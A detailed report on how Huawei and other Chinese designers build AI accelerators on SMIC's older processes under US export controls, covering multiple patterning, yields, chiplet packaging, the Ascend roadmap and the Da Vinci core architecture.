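# How Huawei and other Chinese designers build AI chips on older manufacturing processes

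## What an AI chip consists of, and what export controls deny Chinese designers

Huawei, an electronics and telecommunications company based in Shenzhen, has sold AI chips under the name Ascend since 2018. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The American company Nvidia leads the world market for these chips, and the United States restricts what Nvidia may sell to China. It also restricts access to the factories, chipmaking machines and memory that a Chinese company would need to match Nvidia's chips. Huawei and several smaller Chinese designers therefore use older manufacturing processes and try to recover the lost performance through how they design, package and connect their chips.

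Like Nvidia, Huawei designs chips and leaves most of the manufacturing to a foundry, a factory that makes chips other companies design. Nvidia uses TSMC of Taiwan, which has the most advanced processes in the world. Huawei also used TSMC until 2020 and now relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading foundry. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, has only recently begun to make the kind of memory that accelerators need.

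### Inside the package

People use the word "chip" both for a single piece of silicon and for the finished device, which may contain a dozen pieces. A single piece, cut from a wafer, is called a die. In this report, "chip" means the complete package, including its memory.

The logic die does the arithmetic. Much of its area is a repeated pattern of cores, each with its own arithmetic units and a little fast memory. In the Ascend 910, Huawei's first large accelerator, each core had one matrix unit, which supplied most of the performance, and one vector unit for the simpler operations between matrix multiplications. A logic die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², because the lithography machine that prints the circuit onto the wafer can expose only a limited area at once. Designers who want more logic put several dies in one package. Dies designed to be combined this way are called chiplets.

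A large language model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, do not fit on a logic die, so they are stored in separate memory. Most leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed right beside the logic. Connecting the two takes thousands of wires, packed far more densely than a circuit board allows, so both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with copper wiring and no transistors. The size of the interposer limits how much silicon one package can hold. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

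Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the network between them is in effect one more component. The group of chips that share a system's fastest network is called its scale-up domain, and software can treat it almost as one machine. In Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, the domain is a single cabinet of 72 chips. According to the research group Epoch AI, each chip reads its own memory at 8 terabytes per second (TB/s), sends data to the rest of the cabinet at 0.9 TB/s, and sends data to chips outside it at 0.1 TB/s, so bandwidth falls by a factor of about nine at each step. To make up for weaker individual chips, Huawei uses a much larger domain, with 384 chips in the system it launched in 2025.

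### Peak throughput, and what a better process adds to it

Foundries label each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, with a length such as 7 nm or 3 nm, but the length no longer matches any part of the transistor. Transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), is a better way to compare nodes. Published densities are usually calculated from a node's standard logic cells, and the average across a finished chip is lower. Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P process, used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, at roughly 224 MTr/mm² and SMIC's best mass-production process at 113.

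Throughput also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number: 16 in FP16 and BF16, 8 in FP8, and 4 in FP4. A multiplier for shorter numbers needs fewer transistors, so designers can get roughly twice the operations from similar silicon each time they halve the length. A throughput figure therefore means very little without its number format. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's Eric Xu (2025) rated the Ascend 950 at 1 PFLOPS (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second) in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4.

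Peak throughput is a product of four factors:

> peak throughput = arithmetic units per mm² × mm² of logic × operations per unit per cycle × clock speed

This assumes that every unit works in every cycle. Real programs leave many of them idle, and the fraction of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilisation:

> delivered throughput = peak throughput × utilisation

The number of cores already reflects both density and area, so a shorter calculation from a chip's specifications is usually possible. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used technical documentation to do this for Huawei's second-generation chip, the Ascend 910B. Each core performs 8,704 FP16 operations per cycle. The 910B3 model has 20 active cores and runs at 1.8 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these figures gives 313 trillion operations per second, or 313 TFLOPS.

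The same analysis shows that peak figures for different chips may not be comparable. The best 910B reaches 400 TFLOPS in FP16, against 320 for the best 910, although it has at most 25 active cores and the older chip had up to 32. CSET attributes half of the gain to a faster clock and a quarter to a second vector unit in each core. The remaining quarter appears only because Huawei included the vector units in the newer chip's total but not in the older one's. Counting the vector units in both totals reduces the gain to 60 TFLOPS.

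A better node directly increases the first factor, units per mm². It also helps the clock indirectly, because smaller transistors generally use less energy each time they switch. Every package has a power limit, so the designer can use the energy saved to raise the clock or keep more units running.

The other factors do not depend on the node in this way. The area of logic depends on the lithography field, the interposer and the yield, which is the share of manufactured dies that work. A foundry with few defects can make large dies economically, even on an old node. Operations per unit per cycle depend on the architecture and number format, and utilisation depends on memory, network and software.

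A designer without access to the best node can still do a good deal with the other factors, but so can Nvidia. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia is also enlarging its packages and speeding up its memory, starting from about twice the transistor density. Because the factors multiply, a Chinese designer gains ground only by pushing one of the others further than Nvidia does.

How much a chip's peak arithmetic speed matters depends on the work. A language model runs in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory in many multiplications, and arithmetic speed limits how fast this stage runs. During decode, the chip produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, it must read the weights again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so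 far.

A chip with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 100 GB of weights can read those weights at most 40 times a second. If each pass produces one token, the chip can generate an answer at no more than 40 tokens a second, however many FLOPS it has. Operators serve many users in each pass so that one read of the weights produces tokens for all of them. This raises total output but not the maximum speed for each user. Huawei therefore makes one version of its current-generation chip, the Ascend 950, for prefill and another, with faster memory, for decode and training.

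### The controls from 2019 to November 2026

The controls began with Huawei, which the US Department of Commerce put on its Entity List in May 2019. American firms need a licence to supply a listed organisation. As a foreign company, TSMC could still supply Huawei, and it made the Ascend 910 on a 7 nm process. In 2020 the department applied its foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which extended the licence requirement to goods made abroad with American technology, and TSMC stopped production. According to CSET, Huawei then took at least two years to redesign the chip and have SMIC make it. The redesigned chip, the 910B, first appears in technical documents in October 2022.

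That same month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, extended the controls to China as a whole. The October 2022 rules limited the purchase of high-end chips and the means of making them. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a second package, issued a year later, that closed loopholes in the first. The limits on equipment matter most for Chinese designers. SMIC cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which TSMC uses for its finest layers, and Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of a 5 nm process before the end of the decade. This limits units per mm², the first factor in the formula.

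BIS extended its export controls to HBM in December 2024. Chinese chipmakers have since had no legal access to the latest AI memory from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea or Micron of the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Slower memory lowers utilisation, especially in decode. A memory shortage also limits how many chips Huawei can finish, however many logic dies SMIC makes.

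Chinese designers have still obtained foreign parts despite these controls. According to a teardown cited by Epoch AI, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, contained logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 rule took effect, and it expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The 910C is therefore a poor test of what Chinese manufacturers can do on their own. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, should be a better one.

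US policy on finished Nvidia chips has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the export limits, and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200. The rule that followed took effect on 15 January 2026 and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

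Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, according to the Federal Register (2026). A third party must also test the chips in the United States, and they would presumably incur a 25% tariff on entry, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The Straits Times reported that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are not directly available in China, though modest quantities of its most advanced products are smuggled in.

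Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August 2026 (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter but was no longer shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter includes no sales of these chips to China.

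Two days later, BIS put another rule into force, aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs 989.5 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format FP16, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s, which is small for a data centre.

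The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips shipped there could be sent on to China. Foundries and packaging companies must already presume that an advanced logic chip from a designer without approved status is a restricted data-centre chip. The rule now gives them fewer ways to show otherwise, depending on where the designer or its parent company has its headquarters. This makes it even harder for Chinese accelerator designers to use a foundry outside China.

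### The Ascend line

Huawei expects the manufacturing gap to last and is planning accordingly. Xu told the company's 2025 conference that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time", and that Huawei had to build on the nodes it could get. He still promised a new generation about once a year, with double the computing power each time.

| Chip | Date |
|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 2019 |
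| Ascend 910B | 2022 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 (large-scale deployment) |
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 (planned) |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 (planned) |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 (planned) |
| Ascend 990 | 2030 (expected) |

PR stands for prefill and recommendation, and DT stands for decode and training. In 2025 Xu announced a single Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. On 17 September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman David Wang announced that it would be split into two versions, both due earlier than that, as AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported. At the same event he confirmed 2028 for the 970 and 2029 for the 980, according to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Epoch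 AI expects the first Ascend with LogicFolding in 2030. LogicFolding is Huawei's name for splitting a circuit over two or more bonded layers of silicon. Until then every chip in the table has to get its performance from single-layer logic dies, which for most of them come from SMIC.

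## Making logic dies without EUV lithography and joining them in one package

SMIC prints its finest circuits with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. It cannot buy EUV machines, which use 13.5 nm light and can print much finer lines. A single DUV exposure cannot print lines with a pitch (the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next) much below about 80 nm. The lowest wiring layers of a 7 nm-class chip have pitches of around 40 nm, so SMIC has to build up each of these layers in several rounds, a technique called multiple patterning.

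### Printing one layer in several rounds

In an ordinary round of lithography, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, the machine projects the pattern of a mask onto the film, and etching transfers the pattern to the material below. The simplest way to get past the 80 nm limit is to split the pattern between two masks. The first exposure prints every second line, and the second prints the lines in between.

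The trouble with this method is alignment. Suppose that the lines and the gaps are each meant to be 20 nm wide. If the second exposure lands 4 nm too far to one side, the gaps become 16 nm and 24 nm in turn, and wires that sit too close together can short-circuit. For dense parallel lines, factories therefore prefer self-aligned double patterning:

1. One exposure prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm.
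2. The factory covers them with a thin, even film and etches it back until it remains only on the sides of each line.
3. It removes the temporary lines. Each leaves behind two thin walls, so the walls have a pitch of 40 nm.
4. It etches the layer below, using the walls as a mask.
5. Further exposures cut the long parallel lines into the separate pieces that the circuit needs.

The film's thickness now sets the spacing, so the lines no longer depend on a second exposure landing in the right place, although the cuts still do. Repeating steps 2 and 3 halves the pitch again. This is called quadruple patterning, and it turns temporary lines at a 128 nm pitch into final lines at a 32 nm pitch.

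The best public evidence of where SMIC uses each patterning method is *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor made on SMIC's newest process, N+3, and compared it with a phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an older process that does use EUV. It inferred the patterning method from the pitches and shapes of the lines.

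| Layer | Pitch on SMIC N+3 | Likely method on N+3 | Pitch on TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | Quadruple | 34 nm |
| Lowest metal layer (M0) | 32.5 nm | Quadruple | about 40 nm |
| Second metal layer (M1) | 38 nm | Double | 57 nm |
| Third metal layer (M2) | 40 nm | Double | about 40 nm |

SMIC's lowest metal layer, M0, is even finer than the 36 nm in Intel's current laptop processors, but M0 alone is a poor measure of a process because it only connects transistors within a small block of the circuit. The density of the whole chip also depends on the layers above M0, and those are no finer than TSMC's older ones except at M1.

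Every cut in this patterning needs another exposure, so SMIC's lithography machines finish fewer wafers a day. Export restrictions make it hard for SMIC to compensate by buying more of the best machines. It makes N+3 with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools, according to 3DTested. However, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., September 2025) pointed out that China could still import ASML's NXT:1980 DUV machine, which is fully capable of 7 nm-class logic. The machine could probably make finer features too, if the buyer or a subsidy covers the cost of low throughput and yield.

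Yield falls because each extra step can leave a particle on the wafer, roughen the edge of a line or put a cut in the wrong place. According to Fudzilla, much of the progress in N+3 came from the wiring layers, and small alignment errors can ruin many dies. These errors add up across layers because every wire has to meet the contacts above and below it. Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* describes how SMIC tries to limit them by adjusting the circuit design and the manufacturing process together.

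### SMIC's processes, from N+2 to N+5

SMIC calls its 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and so on. N+2 first appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023 and is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's N7, according to Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. N+3 followed in the Kirin 9030 in late 2025.

Designers build most logic from a library of standard cells, small blocks of a few transistors that all have the same height and sit in rows. Two measurements largely determine how many fit on a die: the height of the cell and the pitch of the transistor gates, which sets its width. If the cells otherwise stay the same,

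> transistor density ∝ 1 / (gate pitch × cell height)

Ahmad and Wagner calculate density from two typical cells, weighting a simple logic gate at 60% and a flip-flop, which stores one bit, at 40%. Their results follow the proportion above almost exactly, so the same proportion also gives an estimate of density for N+2, which they did not list.

| Process | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density (MTr/mm²) |
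|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 nm | 252 nm | about 93 (from the proportion) |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 113.4 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 nm | 240 nm | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 54 nm | 198 nm | 137.8 |
| SMIC N+5 (projected) | 53 nm | 170 nm | 163.6 |

SMIC reached the density of N6 partly by changing the layout of its cells. Each transistor has two fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry its current, whereas early fin-based processes used three or four. Using fewer fins saves area but reduces the current the transistor can carry. SMIC also puts the gate's electrical contact directly on top of its working part, whereas N6 puts it to one side.

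Analysts disagree on how much the transistors themselves changed. According to Wccftech, the teardown firm TechInsights found little improvement over N+2 in fin pitch, gate pitch or basic transistor shape, and attributed most of the gain to the wiring. Ahmad and Wagner, however, measured a gate pitch 9.5% smaller than N+2's. Both agree that N+3 is not yet a 5 nm process, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) places it well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

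The figures for N+4 and N+5 are Ahmad and Wagner's projections of what SMIC could do without EUV. For N+4, SMIC would have to remove one of the five wiring tracks that cross each cell. The third metal layer would then shrink to about 35 nm and need quadruple patterning, and the second probably would too. Each change is plausible on its own, but together they would make N+4 a harder step than N+3 was, with more masks and less room for error.

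For N+5, SMIC would have to make a bigger change and move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. This would free space for signals on the front and let the cells shrink further, but SMIC would have to thin the wafer and align new structures on the back with transistors on the front. Ahmad and Wagner expect the result to match the density of one version of Intel's 18A process at a much higher cost.

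Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 and 960 to use N+3 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to use N+4, which is only about 20% denser. TSMC plans a 1.6 nm-class process for 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one for 2029. N+3 currently has 113 million transistors per mm², compared with 224 million for N3P, the process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. If both companies' processes improve as expected, the gap would stay at about a factor of two.

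The gap in energy use may be wider. In tests that Ahmad and Wagner collected, one of Apple's low-power phone cores did 20% more integer work at 1 watt than the Kirin 9030's fastest core did at 4.5 watts. Apple's core designs account for some of the difference, but TSMC's newer processes also let transistors run at the same speed on a lower voltage, which matters a great deal in an accelerator with a fixed power limit.

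Huawei's own density figures are higher than these. It puts the Kirin 9030 Pro at 155 MTr/mm², according to TrendForce, while Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 on the same chip. Huawei's figure most likely reflects a different mix of cells. Memory cells, for example, are much denser than logic. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's smallest memory cell fits six transistors into 0.026 µm², or about 230 MTr/mm², so a count that includes some of this memory could easily reach 155. Stacking cannot explain the difference because the Kirin 9030 has a single layer, although for later chips Huawei divides the number of transistors in all stacked layers by the area of one layer.

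Whatever the cause, both of Huawei's density figures are about 1.36 times Ahmad and Wagner's equivalents. Huawei's target for 2031, for example, is 400 MTr/mm², which they convert to 295. Comparing Huawei's 155 directly with TSMC's 224 would therefore make SMIC look much closer to TSMC than it is.

### Why large dies fail more often

A single defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of dies with no defects is

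> Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in cm² and D is the average number of defects per cm². Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a phone processor of 137 mm². If 70% of these dies work, D is 0.26 per cm². That is an assumption for the sake of the example, since SMIC does not publish its defect density.

| Die area | Example | Share without defects at D = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
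| 137 mm² | Kirin 9020 phone processor | 70% |
| 400 mm² | Compute die of the Ascend 950 | 35% |
| 665 mm² | Compute die of the Ascend 910C | 18% |
| 800 mm² | Close to the largest possible die | 12% |

A standard 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of 665 mm² or 143 of 400 mm². At this defect density, about 14 of the larger dies or about 50 of the smaller ones would work. Both Ascend chips use two compute dies, so one wafer would supply 7 chips with the larger dies or 25 with the smaller ones. This is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller.

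The gain depends on testing the dies before joining them. If Huawei joined two untested 400 mm² dies, both would have to work, and the chance of that is 35% × 35%, or 12%, the same as for a single 800 mm² die. Testing first lets Huawei discard a bad die without also losing a good one.

Huawei can also sell dies that have a defect, because an accelerator die contains many identical cores and Huawei can switch off a defective one. Lockwood's technical summary of the Ascend line, based on Huawei's architecture white paper, lists three versions of the Ascend 950.

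| Active cores | FP4 throughput | Share of the full version |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2,007 TFLOPS | 100% |
| 32 | 1,784 TFLOPS | 89% |
| 28 | 1,561 TFLOPS | 78% |

For example, suppose that each of the two dies has 18 cores and that the cores fill 60% of its area (the 60% is a guess). At the same defect density, 35% of the dies would be perfect. Accepting dies with one or two bad cores, which still leaves enough cores for the 32-core version, would raise the usable share to about 65%. Most of the remaining dies would have a defect outside the cores, in circuits that the whole die needs. Some of those may be usable too, because the 28-core version of the 950PR also has less cache and less memory (112 GB instead of 128 GB).

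Huawei lists the 950PR, the chip for prefill, only with 32 or 28 cores. Its FP8 throughput is therefore 919 or 804 TFLOPS, below the 1 PFLOPS that Xu announced in 2025. The 950DT comes in all three versions. Huawei may be saving its best dies for the more expensive 950DT, or it may not have had enough of them when the 950PR went on sale.

### Published estimates of SMIC's yield and capacity

Estimates of the actual yield of Ascend dies in 2025 range from about 30% to 40%. The investment bank Mizuho put SMIC's yield at around 30%, according to Wccftech. Morgan Stanley also estimated 30% for the Ascend 910B in 2025 and expected 70% by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40% for the 910C and a target of 60%, which would bring Huawei close to the industry standard. Tsai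 and Li add that the Ascend line had made a profit for the first time, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*.

These percentages are hard to compare with the formula. A 40% yield on a 665 mm² die implies about 0.14 defects per cm² if every defect is fatal, roughly half the density in the example. The density could also be higher if many of the dies counted as good are sold with cores switched off. A yield for the 910C may refer to the finished package, which can fail even when its dies work.

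Evidence on yields for SMIC's newer processes is even weaker, and none of the available claims deserves much weight. A TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expected N+3 to have serious yield problems. Wccftech reported that one leaker claimed a 60–70% yield for a 5 nm-class process and that another leaker dismissed the figure as invented. A press report copied to the SemiWiki forum gave a yield of about 30%, with prices 50% above TSMC's.

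Estimates of capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, made what they called a conservative forecast that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Five months later the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the whole country's current output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably also per month. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei as reporting a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Part of the difference may be that the forecast measures capacity and Nikkei's figure measures output, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it.

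Demand for SMIC's wafers is high. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) called SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint than design skill. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). SMIC also uses its advanced capacity to make phone processors. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that it gave only a small share of that capacity to Ascend, because small phone dies yielded better and made more business sense.

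The Chinese government is trying to spread the work to other factories. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, on government orders. Huawei is also building up its own network of factories. Patel and colleagues cited reports that those factories could together produce more than SMIC as early as 2026, but Nikkei's sources said in February 2026 that several were still preparing to make advanced chips.

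### Where the dies of the 910C came from

In April 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had examined 910B and 910C chips and found TSMC dies in all of them. According to the passage quoted by TechPowerUp, Huawei got around the sanctions by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. The Financial Times report and Lockwood's summary instead describe the 910C as a product of SMIC's N+2 process.

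Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die appeared to be the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and shipping that die.

The TSMC stockpile was large enough to account for nearly all of Huawei's output, although SMIC made some dies and a few samples cannot show where every die came from. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies. They also estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. Those chips would need about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if one package in five fails.

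The 910C shows that Huawei can design a competitive accelerator for a 7 nm process and package two large dies together, but it shows very little about whether SMIC can make such dies in quantity. The reported 40% yield is also in doubt because it is unclear how many of the chips it was based on contained dies made by SMIC.

Misidentifying who made a die can lead to wrong conclusions about the manufacturing process. The 910B's compute die measures 666 mm², against 456 mm² for the original Ascend 910, although it has fewer cores. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* assumed that SMIC had made the newer die and suggested that SMIC's transistors were less dense. If TSMC made the die, its size can't be used to judge SMIC's process.

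The Ascend 950 is expected to rely more on SMIC, but this is still unconfirmed. In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner still described teardowns of Ascend chips as future work. The strongest evidence of what SMIC can make is therefore a phone processor of about 140 mm², roughly a third the size of one compute die in the 950.

### Joining the dies

Huawei has used chiplets since its first large accelerator, the Ascend 910 of 2019. According to TechInsights, the 910 had one compute die and a separate 168 mm² die for input and output (I/O). Its package also held four stacks of memory and two blank dies that kept the package even. The 910C has two compute dies of about 665 mm² each. The 950 has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each and two I/O dies. The I/O dies handle its connections to other chips, which leaves more of the compute dies free for arithmetic.

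The smaller dies reduce performance. The 950 has about 800 mm² of compute silicon, 40% less than the 910C, and its best version reaches 547 TFLOPS in 16-bit formats, compared with about 800 for the 910C. Huawei compensated mainly by adding shorter number formats, which the 910C does not support.

Two dies need a very fast connection to behave as one. In the 950, both compute dies share 128 MB of cache, so a core on one die regularly needs data held on the other. In a package with HBM, the interposer also has to carry the memory traffic. Each of the 910C's eight HBM stacks has 1,024 data lines, so memory alone takes more than 8,000 wires. Power for all the dies also comes up through the interposer. The assembly must stay flat as it heats up, even though silicon and the material underneath expand at different rates.

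Every part that the packaging firm attaches is another opportunity for failure. If each part succeeds with probability p, a package of n parts works with probability

> package yield = pⁿ

Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for the 910B and 910C. A 910C has ten main parts, two compute dies and eight memory stacks, so an 80% yield implies a success rate of about 97.8% per part. At the same rate, a package with twice as many parts would have a yield of 64%.

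When a package fails, all of its parts are usually lost, including dies and memory that had passed their tests. Morgan Stanley estimated that a 910C cost Huawei 110,000 yuan in 2025, or about $15,000, and most of that is lost if the package fails at the end of production. The eight memory stacks may be the worst loss, because Huawei cannot simply buy more.

Huawei's plans still depend on larger packages. The company plans to double FP8 throughput from the 950 to the 960 and again from the 960 to the 970, going from 1 to 4 PFLOPS. The move to N+4 provides only a factor of 1.2. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei will need larger dies, more dies per package, or both to achieve the remaining factor of 3.3, and calls the plan "largely a packaging roadmap rather than a process-node roadmap".

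If the remaining gain came only from more area, the 970 would need about 2,700 mm² of compute silicon, or nearly seven dies of the present size. Using fewer, larger dies would bring back the yield problem. Better cores or a faster clock could provide some of the gain, so seven dies is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

The 960 will be an early test, because it is due to double the throughput of the 950 on the same process. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* argues that it cannot simply be two 950s in one package, since it supports a new number format and its bandwidth to other chips was to grow only from 2.0 to 2.2 TB/s. The new format points to redesigned compute dies. The small increase in bandwidth is weaker evidence, because Huawei puts I/O on separate dies and could add compute dies without adding I/O dies.

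TSMC is also quickly increasing the size of its packages, which it measures in multiples of the largest possible die, about 850 mm². According to Epoch AI, the limit rises from 5.5 times this area (roughly 4,700 mm²) in 2026 to 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times (roughly 11,900 mm²) in 2028. An Ascend 970 with 2,700 mm² of compute silicon, plus memory and I/O dies, would probably come close to the 2026 limit. Huawei's partners would therefore have to make packages in late 2028 about as large as those TSMC offers Nvidia now.

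China is better placed in packaging than in lithography. Chip companies around the world have outsourced assembly to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and Epoch AI counts packaging among the country's strengths. But most of that experience is with simpler products than a large interposer carrying logic and HBM. Patel and colleagues assumed lower packaging yields in China than at ASE of Taiwan or Amkor of the United States. They also report that JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack HBM for CXMT, so both firms would be learning to make memory stacks and larger packages at the same time.

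## Chip architecture and low-precision arithmetic

Huawei depends on other companies for the density and area of its silicon, but it designs the circuits itself. Its current design, the Ascend 950, is slower than the 910C in 16-bit formats but reaches a far higher peak speed in formats with fewer bits.

### The Da Vinci core

Both chips use a core design called Da Vinci, whose matrix unit Huawei calls the Cube. Since the 910B, Huawei has built the matrix and vector units as separate cores that each run their own program, with two vector cores for each Cube core. The core counts below include only Cube cores.

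According to Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x*, the Cube multiplies two 16×16 matrices of 16-bit numbers in one cycle. Each of the 256 numbers in the result is a sum of 16 products, so this takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or 8,192 operations. The Cube needs only 512 input numbers because it uses each one 16 times, while a vector unit would have to read 8,192 numbers to do the same multiplications. CSET counted 8,704 operations per cycle for a 910B core, which includes another 512 from the core's two vector units.

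Suppose that a program multiplies two large matrices, A and B, and one core computes a 128×128 block of the result. With the buffer sizes that *AMLA* (2025) gives for the 910C, the work goes as follows:

1. The core's transfer engine copies strips of A and B from HBM, through the L2 cache, into the core's L1 buffer (512 KB).
2. It copies a 128×128 tile of A into a buffer called L0A and the matching tile of B into L0B. A tile takes 32 KB and each buffer holds 64 KB, so the next tile can arrive while the Cube works on the current one.
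3. The Cube multiplies the two tiles in 16×16 pieces. This takes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 cycles, or about 0.3 microseconds at 1.8 GHz.
4. The Cube adds the result to a running total in a third buffer, L0C (128 KB), which keeps 32 bits per number to limit rounding errors.
5. After the last pair of tiles, the core converts the totals to 16 bits and sends them to memory.

Most processors have caches that automatically keep recent data near the arithmetic units. On an Ascend chip, software has to schedule the transfers explicitly, according to *Ascend to Science* (2026). Poor scheduling hurts performance because HBM is slow compared with the Cube. The original 910 could do 256 TFLOPS in FP16 but read only 1.2 TB/s, so by the calculation in *SGEMM-cube* (2025) it had to perform about 213 operations per byte to stay busy. The same division gives 244 for the 910C. Multiplying one pair of 128×128 tiles performs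 only 64 operations per byte, so a good program reuses each tile several times before fetching new data from HBM.

### What changed in the Ascend 950

Language models constantly switch between matrix and vector work. In attention, the step that relates each token to the others, the Cube computes a block of scores, the vector cores turn the scores into weights, and the Cube uses the weights in another multiplication. In the 910B and 910C, the Cube and vector cores share no local memory, so the Cube has to write a 128×128 block of 32-bit scores (64 KB) to the L2 cache or HBM, and the vector cores have to read it back.

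The newer core connects the Cube's buffers directly to those of the vector cores. Huawei does not name the chip that uses this core, but the core's number formats and new execution mode match those of the 950.

Newer Ascend vector units also support SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads). Earlier ones used only SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction processes a row of numbers, such as 128 16-bit numbers. SIMD works well when the numbers are adjacent in memory and all need the same operation. With SIMT, the programmer writes code for a single element, and the hardware runs up to 2,048 copies of it, called threads, each of which can read from a different address.

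Nvidia's CUDA software also uses SIMT, so adopting it should make Ascend chips easier to program. But it takes up chip area, because each new vector core has a 128 KB register file for its threads, or about 9 MB across the 72 vector cores of a full chip. Epoch AI points out that Huawei used this area while making the dies smaller.

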